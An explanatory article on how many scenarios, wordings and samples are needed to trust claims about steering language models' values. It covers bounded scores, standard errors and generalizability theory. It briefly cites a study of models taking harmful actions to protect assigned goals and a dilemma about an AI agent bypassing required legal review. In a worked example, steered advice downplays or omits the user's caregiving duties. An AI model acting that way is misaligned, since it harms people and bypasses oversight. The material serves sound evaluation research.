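# How many scenarios are needed before claims about steering model values can be trusted

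## What does it mean to steer a model's values, and how is the effect measured?

A language model that gives advice has to weigh considerations that people rank differently, such as independence and duty to family. Steering a model's values means deliberately trying to change which of these considerations it favours. Researchers do this to fit advice to a particular user, to make a product follow a written list of principles, or to find out how hard a model's defaults are to change. They measure the effect by running the model on a set of test situations, and usually report one number for the whole set.

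*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) gives a good example of such a situation. Someone is offered a six-month, fully funded residency to produce a series on street vendors, with no boss and a free choice of cities. The same person coordinates medicine deliveries and rides for three older neighbours twice a week, and feeds a sister's newborn twins in the late evenings. Others could step in, but they would have to scramble, and some small harms might result. The person asks the model what matters most here.

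Without steering, the model advised staying and stressed care and dependability. It still advised staying when the prompt included the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity, and that answer began "Leave the residency program for now." Poole and Jahanbakhsh then steered the model toward achievement and self-direction, which this user had rated highly in a questionnaire. They used three methods, alone and in combination, and each time the model favoured going. Under a steering prompt, the model remarked that arrangements for the neighbours seemed to be in place, which was more optimistic than what the user had written. With steered activations, it mentioned neither the neighbours nor the twins. The fine-tuned version began with "Take the residency opportunity" and suggested that the experience might later help the neighbourhood.

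### What counts as a value

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) define a value in a way that can be tested without deciding whether a model cares about anything. Each of their scenarios consists of a description, two available actions, and two values that recommend different actions. A value is a function that takes a scenario and returns one of the actions. A model holds the value of self-direction, in this sense, to the extent that it chooses what self-direction recommends. The two values have to conflict because if self-direction and care both recommended the residency, the model's answer wouldn't show which of them it favours.

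Loosely defined, a scenario is a described situation in which a model must act or give advice and at least two values conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory places 19 of them on a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. They paired values from different regions of the circle, had a language model write dilemmas for each pair, and used other models to check that both sides of each dilemma were defensible. This gave them 1,501 scenarios.

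A value in this sense depends partly on how one asks about it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models show structured priorities when values conflict, but that these depend on how they are elicited. For instance, *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) found that models favor user autonomy more and harmlessness less when they answer freely than when they pick from multiple choices.

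### Three ways of steering

The simplest way to steer a model's values is to put an instruction in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh named two target values in the standing instructions that precede the user's message, defined them briefly, and told the model that the user held them strongly. They also listed values to rank lower, and the model's advice matched users' priorities less well without that list. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, but it stops working once someone removes the instruction.

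Activation steering intervenes while the model is computing. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, the activations, represents the text so far. Researchers run the model on pairs of responses, one expressing the value and one not, and extract the typical difference in activations. In the widely used variant that *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) examines, this is simply the mean difference. The result is a steering vector *v*, which they add to the activations *h* as the model writes:

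h ← h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used α = 1 and added their vectors at layers 15 to 21 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Steering one value usually changes others too. *Steering Geometry* (2026), which covers 20 of Schwartz's values, reports that the methods most faithful to his circular model of values also raise compatible values and suppress opposing ones.

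Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes, so the prompt doesn't have to mention the value. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on responses that display the value. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues generated 5,000 of these per value. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training item is a pair of responses to the same prompt, and training makes the one that fits the value more likely relative to the other. The same team used 4,000 pairs per value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also used DPO, but they left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each value.

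### The steering effect

To measure any of this, researchers give each response a score, say 1 if it takes the target value's side, 0 if it takes the other, and something in between if it leans. The steering effect in one scenario is the steered score minus the unsteered score, with the scenario and its wording held fixed:

dᵢ = sᵢ(steered) − sᵢ(unsteered)

In the residency scenario, steering changed the model's advice from staying to going, so the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If the model had already recommended going without steering, the effect would have been zero, no matter how strong the steering was. The average steering effect is the sum of the effects dᵢ divided by the number of scenarios, n.

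The scorer is usually another language model, which is a weak point. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people to rate how strongly responses expressed particular values, their ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with the automatic rater's. On a scale from 1 to 6, the human ratings of the targeted values rose from 4.44 without steering to 4.62 with a steering prompt. This shift is real but slight, and smaller than a reader would expect from the residency example.

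A single score can also miss other effects of steering, as Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) argue from text-rewriting experiments in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, an automatic judge rated the logical quality of the advice at about 4.0 out of 5 without steering and 3.5 with activation steering. They suspect that the judge gave the steered advice lower scores partly because of the values it expressed.

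### Scores that adjust for the starting point

Steerability is how far a model's expressed values can move toward a chosen target. The average steering effect is one summary of it, but a model that already takes the target's side in 90% of scenarios can gain at most 0.1. Many researchers therefore rescale. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, divided the movement toward the target by the distance between the two extremes of behaviour. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues divide by the room left in the direction of travel. Let *a* be the model's average alignment with a value before training, over all scenarios that involve the value, and *a′* the average afterwards. Their score is

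(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if alignment rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

If alignment rises from 0.60 to 0.80, training has closed 0.20 of the 0.40 gap to perfect alignment, so the score is 0.5. If alignment falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the model has lost 0.15 of its original 0.60, so the score is −0.25. The score ranges from −1, where the model never sides with the value after training, to +1, where it always does.

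The divisor becomes tiny near the ends of the scale. The table adds four invented cases to the two worked through above, each with a change of 0.02, or two answers in a hundred.

| Alignment before | Alignment after | Plain difference | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| 0.96 | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.50 |
| 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
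| 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.50 |

Two changed answers near the top of the scale get the same score as twenty in the middle. Worse, the bounded score gives more weight to a change toward the nearer end of the scale than to an equal change away from it. Suppose steering has no effect on a model that starts at 0.96, and chance alone moves the second measurement to 0.98 or 0.94 with equal probability. The plain difference averages zero, but the bounded score averages about +0.24, so noise looks like successful steering. For a model that starts at 0.04, the same noise gives an average score of −0.24 and looks like steering that backfires.

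The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues average over scenarios first, then divide once. For example, if one scenario rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and another from 0.10 to 0.20, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.575, which gives a score of 0.15. Scoring each scenario separately and then averaging gives 0.31.

Physics teachers use the same two-part formula, under the name "normalized change", to compare students' test results before and after a course. Dringoli, Kolosova and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of content sequencing on quantitative problem-solving*, tried several such formulas on one experiment about the order of teaching material. When they divided every change by the room left to improve, students who saw concepts first gained more than those who saw theory first, with p = 0.03 (the probability of a gap at least that large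 if the order made no difference). With normalized change, p was 0.24. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, studied 4,551 students and found that dividing by the room left favours groups that start with high scores. They note that normalized change is still sensitive to how the scores before and after are distributed.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues had a good reason for using their formula. An earlier score divided by 1 − a even when alignment fell, so a drop from a high starting level could produce a very large negative number. The lowest score in one of their comparisons was −6.20, against −0.79 with the new formula. They also checked that the choice of formula hardly affects which values come out as more or less steerable. It does affect how large the steering appears. For one model, training on a value raised that value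 by 0.33 on the bounded score and by 0.17 as a plain difference. Anyone quoting the bounded score should also give the starting level.

### Mean, variance, standard error and confidence interval

For example, eight scenarios might have steering effects of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1. These made-up numbers add up to 1.6, so the **mean** is 1.6 / 8 = 0.2.

The **variance** measures how far the effects spread around their mean. To calculate it, we subtract the mean from each effect, square the results, add them up, and divide by one less than the number of scenarios, which gives 0.28 / 7 = 0.04. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, 0.2. This is roughly how far a typical scenario's effect is from the mean, and here it is as large as the mean.

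The **standard error** estimates how much the mean would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new sets of eight scenarios drawn in the same way. It is the square root of the variance divided by the number of scenarios, here √(0.04 / 8) ≈ 0.07. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many scenarios, 32 instead of 8.

A **95% confidence interval** is a range around the mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives a range of 0.06 to 0.34. This formula assumes many scenarios. With only eight, the textbook correction replaces 1.96 with 2.36, and the interval widens to 0.03 to 0.37. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, the 95% is the share of such intervals, over very many studies,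 that would contain the true value if every assumption behind them held. It does not mean that the true average has a 95% chance of lying between 0.03 and 0.37, a reading the guide lists as a fallacy.

The steering effect is calculated by subtracting within each scenario, which usually reduces the standard error. Some dilemmas lead a model to favor one side whether or not anyone steers it, and the subtraction removes that shared tendency. In Miller's formula for paired comparisons, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the two scores vary together. If steered and unsteered scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

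### These scenarios, or scenarios of this kind

The standard error relies on Miller's assumption that the questions in a test are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The interval describes the average over that population. A claim that steering worked in these eight scenarios does not need the interval. Their average effect was 0.2, and the remaining doubt is whether the model would give the same answers if asked again. A claim that steering works in scenarios of this kind also covers situations that nobody has run, so the plausible range for the average effect is 0.03 to 0.37, provided that the eight are a fair sample.

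*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for tests of ability. It calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

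Three methods each reversed the advice in the residency scenario, so a claim about what happened there is easy to support. That one case is almost no evidence about other dilemmas. Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored 20,064 responses for each way of personalizing the advice by running 132 scenarios for each of 152 user profiles. A claim about new dilemmas depends on the 132 scenarios rather than the total number of responses. A language model wrote all of the scenarios, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh caution that their results may not carry over to the full range of questions on which real people seek advice.

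## How does generalizability theory separate the sources of variation?

A scenario's peculiarities affect every response to it, so extra responses can't make up for a lack of scenarios. The wording of a steering instruction likewise affects every response given under it. Generalizability theory, which grew out of educational and psychological testing, estimates how much scenarios and wordings each add to the variance of single scores, and uses those estimates to calculate how much each adds to the uncertainty of an average.

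### From one reliability figure to several sources of error

Classical test theory treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. Reliability is the share of the variance between people that comes from their true scores. *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004) revisits coefficient alpha, a formula for calculating reliability that the psychologist Lee Cronbach published in 1951. But a single error term doesn't show whether a student would have scored differently with another examiner, on another day or on other questions.

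In 1963, Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on a theory that separates these errors (Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*). *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the theory to measurements that can vary in several respects at once. With a fourth author, Nanda, they brought the work together in a 1972 monograph, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which came mainly out of research from the 1960s, according to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020). Recent work usually also cites Brennan's 2001 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*, which presents the theory as a looser form of classical test theory.

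Gleser and colleagues gave the example of a nurse weighing someone at 11 a.m. on a particular scale. Another nurse, scale or hour would usually have been just as acceptable. The person's universe score is the mean over all the observations that the investigator would have accepted. An investigator who studies how weight changes from hour to hour has to hold the time fixed, and therefore has a different universe and different errors. In a steering study, a model's universe score is its average steering effect over all the scenarios and wordings that the claim covers.

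*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) separates sources of variance that a single figure would combine, using scores from a science test that California ran in 1989–90. Students did five practical tasks, such as finding out why fish in a lake were dying, and three raters scored each piece of work from 0 to 4. The variance from general differences between students was 0.298. The variance from the student-by-task interaction, meaning that different students did well on different tasks, was 0.493. The raters ranked the students almost identically, and the residual variance was 0.148.

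If two raters mark the same task, their scores therefore share 0.298 + 0.493 of the relevant total variance of 0.939, or 84%. Only 0.298 of the 0.939, or 32%, would carry over to a different task. Reporting the raters' agreement as the reliability of a one-task test would have badly overstated it. Like raters marking the same task, repeated samples from one steering scenario can agree almost perfectly and still give little information about other scenarios.

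### Objects, facets and designs

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, such as the students in the science test. It is the model if researchers compare the steerability of five language models, and the steering method if they compare prompting with fine-tuning. The facets are the conditions that could have been different without making the result less acceptable, such as scenario, wording and repeated sample. If the claim is about language models in general, model is also a facet.

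In a crossed design, every level of one facet occurs with every level of another, as when researchers write four versions of a steering instruction and try each on every scenario. If they instead paraphrase each dilemma four times, the design is nested, because the paraphrases of the residency dilemma belong to that dilemma alone. Researchers then can't tell whether a style of wording generally makes steering more effective or just happens to suit its scenario. Repeated samples are always nested, since the third response to one input has no special connection with the third response to another.

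The levels of a random facet stand for a larger population, while a fixed facet has only the levels in the test. Ten dilemmas form a random facet if they serve as examples of conflicts between autonomy and security, but a fixed one if a company will only ever put those ten questions to its model. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) used both kinds in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, a study in which two people and seven language models scored essays by 30 learners of Chinese. They treated the raters and the particular writing tasks as random. They treated the two task types, telling a story and answering an email, as fixed because every version of the exam would include both.

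Researchers rarely draw scenarios at random from a list of all dilemmas, so treating scenarios as a random facet assumes that they represent the rest. Brennan says the investigator should at least be able to defend the tasks as a reasonable representation of the domain. Ten variants of the residency dilemma would probably give similar steering effects and a small standard error, but the result would apply only to dilemmas about residencies.

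Models are often treated as fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, on the grounds that evaluators usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of them.

It is less obvious what counts as another wording of the same instruction. Kishore's tutorial on language models as raters, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), counts a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is more permissive and treats a basic prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates document retrieval as samples from a wider set of common strategies. Messing would make step-by-step reasoning a separate part of the design, since it may change what the test measures.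 The stricter rule seems right for steering. "The user values independence" and "the user values independence above everything else" differ in strength as well as wording, so treating them as interchangeable would count the effect of stronger steering as measurement error. Kishore notes that near-identical paraphrases cause the opposite problem, because they hide how much wording matters.

The theory also distinguishes two kinds of study. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variance comes from each source. A decision study, or D-study, uses those estimates to work out how precise a given design would be. Gleser and colleagues originally used "D-study" for the study that collects the data for a decision. For example, a test's publisher estimates the errors, and colleges use the estimates to judge their own applicants' scores. In steering research, researchers could use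 a pilot study as the G-study, then calculate how many scenarios and wordings the main study needs.

### What subtraction cancels

Suppose that a scenario has a baseline b, which is the model's average score without steering, and that steering changes this average by g. Single responses also vary by chance:

unsteered score = b + chance variation

steered score = b + g + chance variation

The steering effect is the second line minus the first, so b drops out but g remains. Three invented scenarios, without the chance variation, show the consequence:

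| Scenario | Unsteered score | Steered score | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The baselines range from 0.10 to 0.80, but that spread doesn't make the average effect of 0.10 less certain, because subtracting each scenario's baseline from its steered score removes it. If both scores for scenario A were 0.20 higher, its effect would still be 0.30. The effects still vary between scenarios, from +0.30 to −0.10. This variation is the scenario-by-steering interaction, which subtraction can't remove.

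*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes the same pattern in psychology experiments where each participant is tested with and without stress. Differences in how strongly stress affects the participants contribute to the standard error of the stress effect, but differences between their average scores don't.

Baselines can still matter indirectly. Scenarios that start near the top of the scale have little room to rise, so they tend to show small effects. Judd and colleagues' model allows for such a link by including a covariance between a participant's average and the size of the effect.

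### A model of the steering effect

For one repeated sample, the steering effect is the sum of five parts:

d = mean + scenario + wording + scenario-by-wording + residual

The study tries to estimate the mean, which is the average steering effect over the whole universe of scenarios and wordings. The scenario part, averaged over all wordings, is how much better or worse steering works in a given scenario than it does overall. The wording part, averaged over all scenarios, is the corresponding difference for a given wording. The scenario-by-wording part covers combinations that work unusually well or badly, such as an instruction about independence that is effective in dilemmas about work but not about family. The residual is mostly chance variation between repeated samples.

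Each part except the mean averages zero over the universe and has a variance component: Vs for scenarios, Vw for wordings, Vsw for their interaction and Ve for the residual. Because the model describes differences, Vs is the variance of the scenario-by-steering interaction. It doesn't include differences between the scenarios' baselines, which subtraction has already removed.

If the parts are independent of one another, the variance of a single steering effect is Vs + Vw + Vsw + Ve. The variance of an average follows from the rule behind the standard error: averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n. What matters is how many separate draws the study has made of each part. With ns scenarios, nw wordings and nr repeated samples in a crossed design, there are:

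- ns separate scenario parts
- nw separate wording parts
- ns × nw separate scenario-by-wording parts
- ns × nw × nr separate residuals

The error variance of the average steering effect is therefore

Vs/ns + Vw/nw + Vsw/(ns nw) + Ve/(ns nw nr)

and its square root is the standard error. More repeated samples reduce only the last term. More wordings don't reduce the first, since all the wordings of a scenario share its scenario part. If each scenario has its own paraphrases, the study draws ns × nw separate wordings, and the second term becomes Vw/(ns nw).

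### An invented study

Suppose researchers steer one fixed model toward autonomy over security. They use a crossed design, testing every combination of 10 scenarios and 4 wordings of the steering instruction, with 25 samples per combination. Each sample consists of one steered and one unsteered response, so the study yields 1,000 steering effects from 2,000 responses. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average steering effect is 0.10.

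The variance components, also invented, are Vs = 0.04, Vw = 0.0025, Vsw = 0.01 and Ve = 0.20. The square root of Vs is 0.2, so a typical scenario's effect differs from the mean effect by about twice the mean, and steering backfires in some scenarios. The residual, Ve, is large because it contains the chance variation of two responses. If each response has a variance of 0.10, their difference has a variance of 0.20.

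| Source | Variance in a single effect | Separate draws | Contribution to error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.0400 | 10 | 0.004000 |
| Wording | 0.0025 | 4 | 0.000625 |
| Scenario-by-wording | 0.0100 | 40 | 0.000250 |
| Residual | 0.2000 | 1,000 | 0.000200 |
| Total | 0.2525 | | 0.005075 |

The square root of 0.005075 is 0.071, which is the standard error of the average steering effect.

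Chance variation between responses makes up 79% of the variance in a single steering effect but only 4% of the error variance of the average. Scenarios make up 16% of the variance in a single effect and 79% of the error variance of the average. The variation in individual responses is therefore a poor guide to the main source of error in the average.

With these components, a 95% confidence interval for the average effect is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or −0.04 to 0.24. The average effect of steering in scenarios of this kind could therefore be zero or slightly negative.

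If the claim is only about these ten scenarios, the scenario facet is fixed. Differences between the scenarios are then part of the average being estimated, so Vs/ns drops out of the error. The other three terms add up to 0.001075, which gives a standard error of 0.033 and an interval of 0.04 to 0.16. The same data therefore support the claim that steering works on average in these ten scenarios, with other wordings of the instruction, much better than they support the claim about scenarios in general.

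### Adding other models

A study that covers several models needs more parts:

d = mean + scenario + wording + model + scenario-by-wording + scenario-by-model + wording-by-model + scenario-by-wording-by-model + residual

The model part shows whether a model is easier to steer than others overall. The scenario-by-model part shows whether it is easier to steer in particular scenarios. If the claim is about models in general, the error variance gains four terms:

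Vm/nm + Vsm/(ns nm) + Vwm/(nw nm) + Vswm/(ns nw nm)

and the number of models, nm, also divides the residual term. Vm/nm is usually the awkward one, because neither more scenarios nor more wordings make it smaller.

In the invented study, the single model is fixed. The model's overall difference from other models is part of its average effect, so Vm adds no error. But Messing points out that a fixed model's interactions with items and prompts still vary over the items and prompts in the sample. The value of 0.04 for Vs therefore combines two effects that the study can't separate: some scenarios may make any model easier to steer, and some may do so only for this one.

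### Two coefficients for rankings, and the error variance for averages

Suppose that researchers want to rank models by steerability, and that every model faces the same scenarios and wordings. A scenario in which all models are easy to steer raises all their averages equally and leaves the ranking as it was. Only the parts that differ between models can disturb it. The relative error variance of one model's average contains just these:

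Vsm/ns + Vwm/nw + Vswm/(ns nw) + Ve/(ns nw nr)

The generalizability coefficient compares it with the variance between models:

Vm / (Vm + relative error variance)

It ranges from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that other scenarios and wordings would produce much the same ranking.

Sometimes the level matters as well as the order, for instance if a company accepts only models with an average steering effect above 0.2, or if researchers compare their result with one from a study that used other scenarios. An unusually easy set of scenarios is then a real source of error. The absolute error variance adds Vs/ns + Vw/nw + Vsw/(ns nw), where Vs, Vw and Vsw now cover only what all models have in common. The dependability coefficient is

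Vm / (Vm + absolute error variance)

and is never higher than the generalizability coefficient. The same formulas work for comparing steering methods, with methods in place of models.

In the California science test, where the object of measurement was the student, five tasks with three raters gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.73 and a dependability coefficient of 0.70. Brennan calculates that ten tasks with one rater would give 0.82 and 0.80. The second design would measure students more reliably with ten ratings each instead of fifteen, because tasks were a larger source of error than raters.

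To judge whether steering works, we compare an average with zero, so we need the standard error of that average rather than either coefficient. The invented study has only one model, so there is no variance between models to put in the formula. Even with several models, a coefficient could mislead. It would be zero if all the models were equally steerable, however precisely the study had measured their average, and it could be high if the models differed greatly, even though each model's average was rather uncertain. Shavelson and Webb count a reduced emphasis on summary coefficients among the theory's major contributions.

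Brennan shows how to plan a study using a calculation that doesn't depend on how much students differ from each other. On the science test, which is scored from 0 to 4, a 95% confidence interval for a student's score with one rater is two points wide with 3 tasks and one point wide with 12.

### When repeated runs agree but other configurations don't

Kishore's tutorial uses a simulated example with known sources of error. Language learners write 120 requests asking a professor for more time, and three language models rate how appropriate each request is on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model rates every request five times with each of four versions of the rating instructions, for 7,200 ratings in total.

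The usual check of reliability is whether repeated runs agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 across the twelve combinations of model and wording, with a median of 0.93. By conventional standards, every combination looks highly reliable.

In the G-study, real differences between the requests had a variance of 1.089. The request-by-wording interaction added 0.052, the request-by-model interaction 0.154, the three-way interaction 0.072, and variation between runs 0.108, for a total of 1.475. When the same model repeats its ratings with the same wording, only the variation between runs changes the ratings, so the expected agreement is 1.367/1.475, or 0.93. Only the 1.089 counts as signal when the question is how requests would rank under another acceptable model and wording, so the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74.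 The dependability coefficient, which also counts differences in average rating between models and between wordings as error, is 0.67.

Both 0.93 and 0.74 are correct, but they apply to different universes of generalization. Five runs of one combination of model and wording raise the generalizability coefficient only to 0.78, whereas four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88. One run of every combination of the three models and four wordings gives 0.93, or 0.98 if the claim covers only these three models.

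Kishore also built a flaw into the data by making the simulated models, unlike the human raters, give higher scores to longer requests. The coefficients didn't reveal this bias because all the models shared it, and the analysis treats consistent errors as signal. It only showed up in a comparison with the human ratings. A steering study has the same weakness if its automatic scorer scores confident language as support for autonomy. The average effect could be very consistent across scenarios and wordings even though the scorer was measuring the wrong thing.

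### Estimating the components

In a real study, researchers don't know the variance components and have to estimate them from the spread of their data at different levels. In the invented study, for example, the 25 steering effects for one scenario and one wording differ only by chance, so their variance is an estimate of Ve.

The averages for the ten scenarios, each over 4 wordings and 25 repeated samples, differ partly because steering works better in some scenarios and partly because of the other sources. Their expected variance is

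Vs + Vsw/4 + Ve/100 = 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.002 = 0.0445

Vw doesn't appear because all ten scenarios use the same four wordings. Once the researchers have estimated Vsw and Ve, they subtract those parts to estimate Vs.

A linear mixed model estimates the average and all the variances in one step. It is a regression with both fixed effects (here, the average steering effect) and random effects (here, the deviations of particular scenarios, wordings and combinations from that average). The software looks for the variances that make the observed data most probable. The usual method, restricted maximum likelihood, also corrects for having estimated the average from the same data. In Kishore's example, its estimates matched those from the subtraction method to three decimals. The model can also handle missing data, such as responses that the scorer can't read. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random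 changed no component by more than 0.001.

Researchers can fit the model to the steering effects or to the separate steered and unsteered scores. With separate scores, the scenario-by-steering interaction appears as variation in slopes, meaning that the difference between the two conditions varies by scenario. The size of the slope variance depends on how the conditions are coded. With 0 for unsteered and 1 for steered, the slope is the steering effect, and its variance across scenarios is Vs. Judd and colleagues use −1 and +1, which halves the slope and makes its variance a quarter of Vs. In the invented study, the output would then show 0.01 instead of 0.04.

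Some designs can't separate all the components. If researchers take only one sample per combination, they can only estimate Vsw and Ve together. This doesn't affect that study's standard error, since both components have the same divisor, but the researchers can't predict how much it would help to take more samples per combination. If they use only one scenario, they can't estimate Vs.

Even a suitable design may give unstable estimates, a problem that Shavelson and Webb call the theory's "Achilles heel". Subtraction can even produce a negative variance, which Cronbach and his co-authors suggested replacing with zero. In Kishore's example, the variance in how harshly models rate was 0.077, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136 because the estimate came from only three models. Ten scenarios give a more stable estimate, but it is still imprecise. If the invented study's researchers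 happened to estimate Vs at exactly 0.04, and the effects followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.017 to 0.14.

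## How much do scores vary with scenario, wording and repeated sampling?

Researchers have measured these sources of variation for knowledge questions, safety ratings, creative tasks and moral dilemmas, and the results seem to conflict. The prompt accounts for 36% of the variance in one study and less than 3% in another. Much of this apparent conflict arises because studies differ in whether they analysed single responses or averages, and in what they counted as a change of wording.

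### Single responses and averages

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models for creative uses of a plastic bottle with ten prompts, and sampled each model-prompt pair 100 times. Differences between models made up 41% of the variance in the originality of single responses, differences between prompts 36%, the model-by-prompt interaction 12% and repeated sampling 11%. For the number of ideas per response, repeated sampling made up 34% of the variance and prompts only 4%.

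The 36% mostly reflects differences in prompting strategy rather than wording. Five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Four others made minor changes, such as rephrasing the request or adding typing errors, and their originality scores were about the same as the basic prompt's. The share for repeated sampling is low partly because a response's originality score is the average over all its ideas, typically about 48, so much of the chance variation cancels out. The study used only one task, so it can't be used to estimate a share for scenarios.

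Messing analysed the variance of the overall score, which is an average, on two tests. The first was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions with an answer key. Three models answered 200 questions with four wordings of the instructions, eight repeated samples and three temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. The second was AILuminate, a safety benchmark without an answer key. Three language models judged 141 responses from four other models to 36 prompts.

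| Source of variance in the overall score | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 72.2% | 20.8% |
| Choice of model (MMLU) or judge (AILuminate) | 6.7% | 43.8% |
| Item-by-model or item-by-judge interaction | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| Wording, including its interactions | 2.7% | 12.4% from wording-by-judge, under 0.5% from wording alone |

Differences between question categories accounted for 7.7% of the variance on MMLU, which was most of the rest. On AILuminate, each remaining source contributed less than 5%.

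MMLU scores depend heavily on which questions are in the test, because some are much harder than others. On AILuminate, by contrast, 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the variance came from borderline responses on which the judges disagreed. The three judge-related sources made up 73% of the variance with all three judges, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge, so a single eccentric judge wasn't responsible.

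The small share for wording on MMLU also depends on leaving out a fifth version of the instructions. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. It didn't ask for a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Including this version and marking the incomplete responses wrong would have raised the share for wording from 2.7% to 70%.

These percentages can't be compared directly with those for single responses, because averaging divides the variance from each source by the number of separate draws. Messing's formula implies that items contribute about 22 times as much variance as judges to a single rating. But judges contribute twice as much as items to the variance of the overall score, because AILuminate had 141 items and only three judges. Repeated sampling is a large source of variance in a single rating but contributes less than 0.5% of the variance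 of the average.

Shares of the variance of an average therefore change with the design, even if the model and the scenarios behave exactly as before. In the invented study, scenarios contributed 79% of the error variance and wordings 12%. With 100 scenarios instead of 10 and everything else unchanged, the calculation becomes:

0.04/100 + 0.0025/4 + 0.01/400 + 0.20/10,000 = 0.00107

Scenarios now contribute 37% and wordings 58%, so someone planning a steering study can't reuse the 72% from MMLU. They need the variance components, which they can divide by the numbers of scenarios and wordings in their own design.

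### Wording can matter in each scenario but not on average

For tests of values, the evidence on wording looks even more contradictory. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built a test called VALACT-15K from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each post has five multiple-choice questions, and each question offers four actions that express different values. The researchers wrote instructions for four tasks, had five language models revise each set, and compared the results across the five versions. Their measure was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

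- 9.3% when models rated themselves on a standard questionnaire about values
- 2.5% when they chose actions in the scenarios
- 1.8% when they had to pick the action that best fitted a named value
- 1.7% when they had to answer as someone who strongly held a named value

The last task is a form of prompt steering. Models chose the action that matched the named value a little under 90% of the time, so 1.7% of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

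The comparison doesn't show that questionnaires are more sensitive to wording than scenarios are, because it doesn't isolate how sensitive a single question of either kind is. The questionnaire has 40 statements for ten values, or about four per value, while each value is an option in about 6,000 of the scenario questions. If a new wording shifts some answers in one direction and others in the opposite direction, the shifts cancel out much better over 6,000 questions than over four. The versions of the questionnaire also differed in substance, with one asking how much each statement was "like me" and another asking how well it matched the model's approach.

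Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested three individual scenarios. In one, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak and must either intervene at once or wait for the legal review its instructions require. Each scenario had five levels of stakes and five complete paraphrases that kept every morally relevant detail. Nine models gave 100 responses to each version.

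At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action in question 99 percentage points more often with one paraphrase than with another. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Chance can't explain gaps this large, since the standard error of a rate based on 100 responses is at most 5 points.

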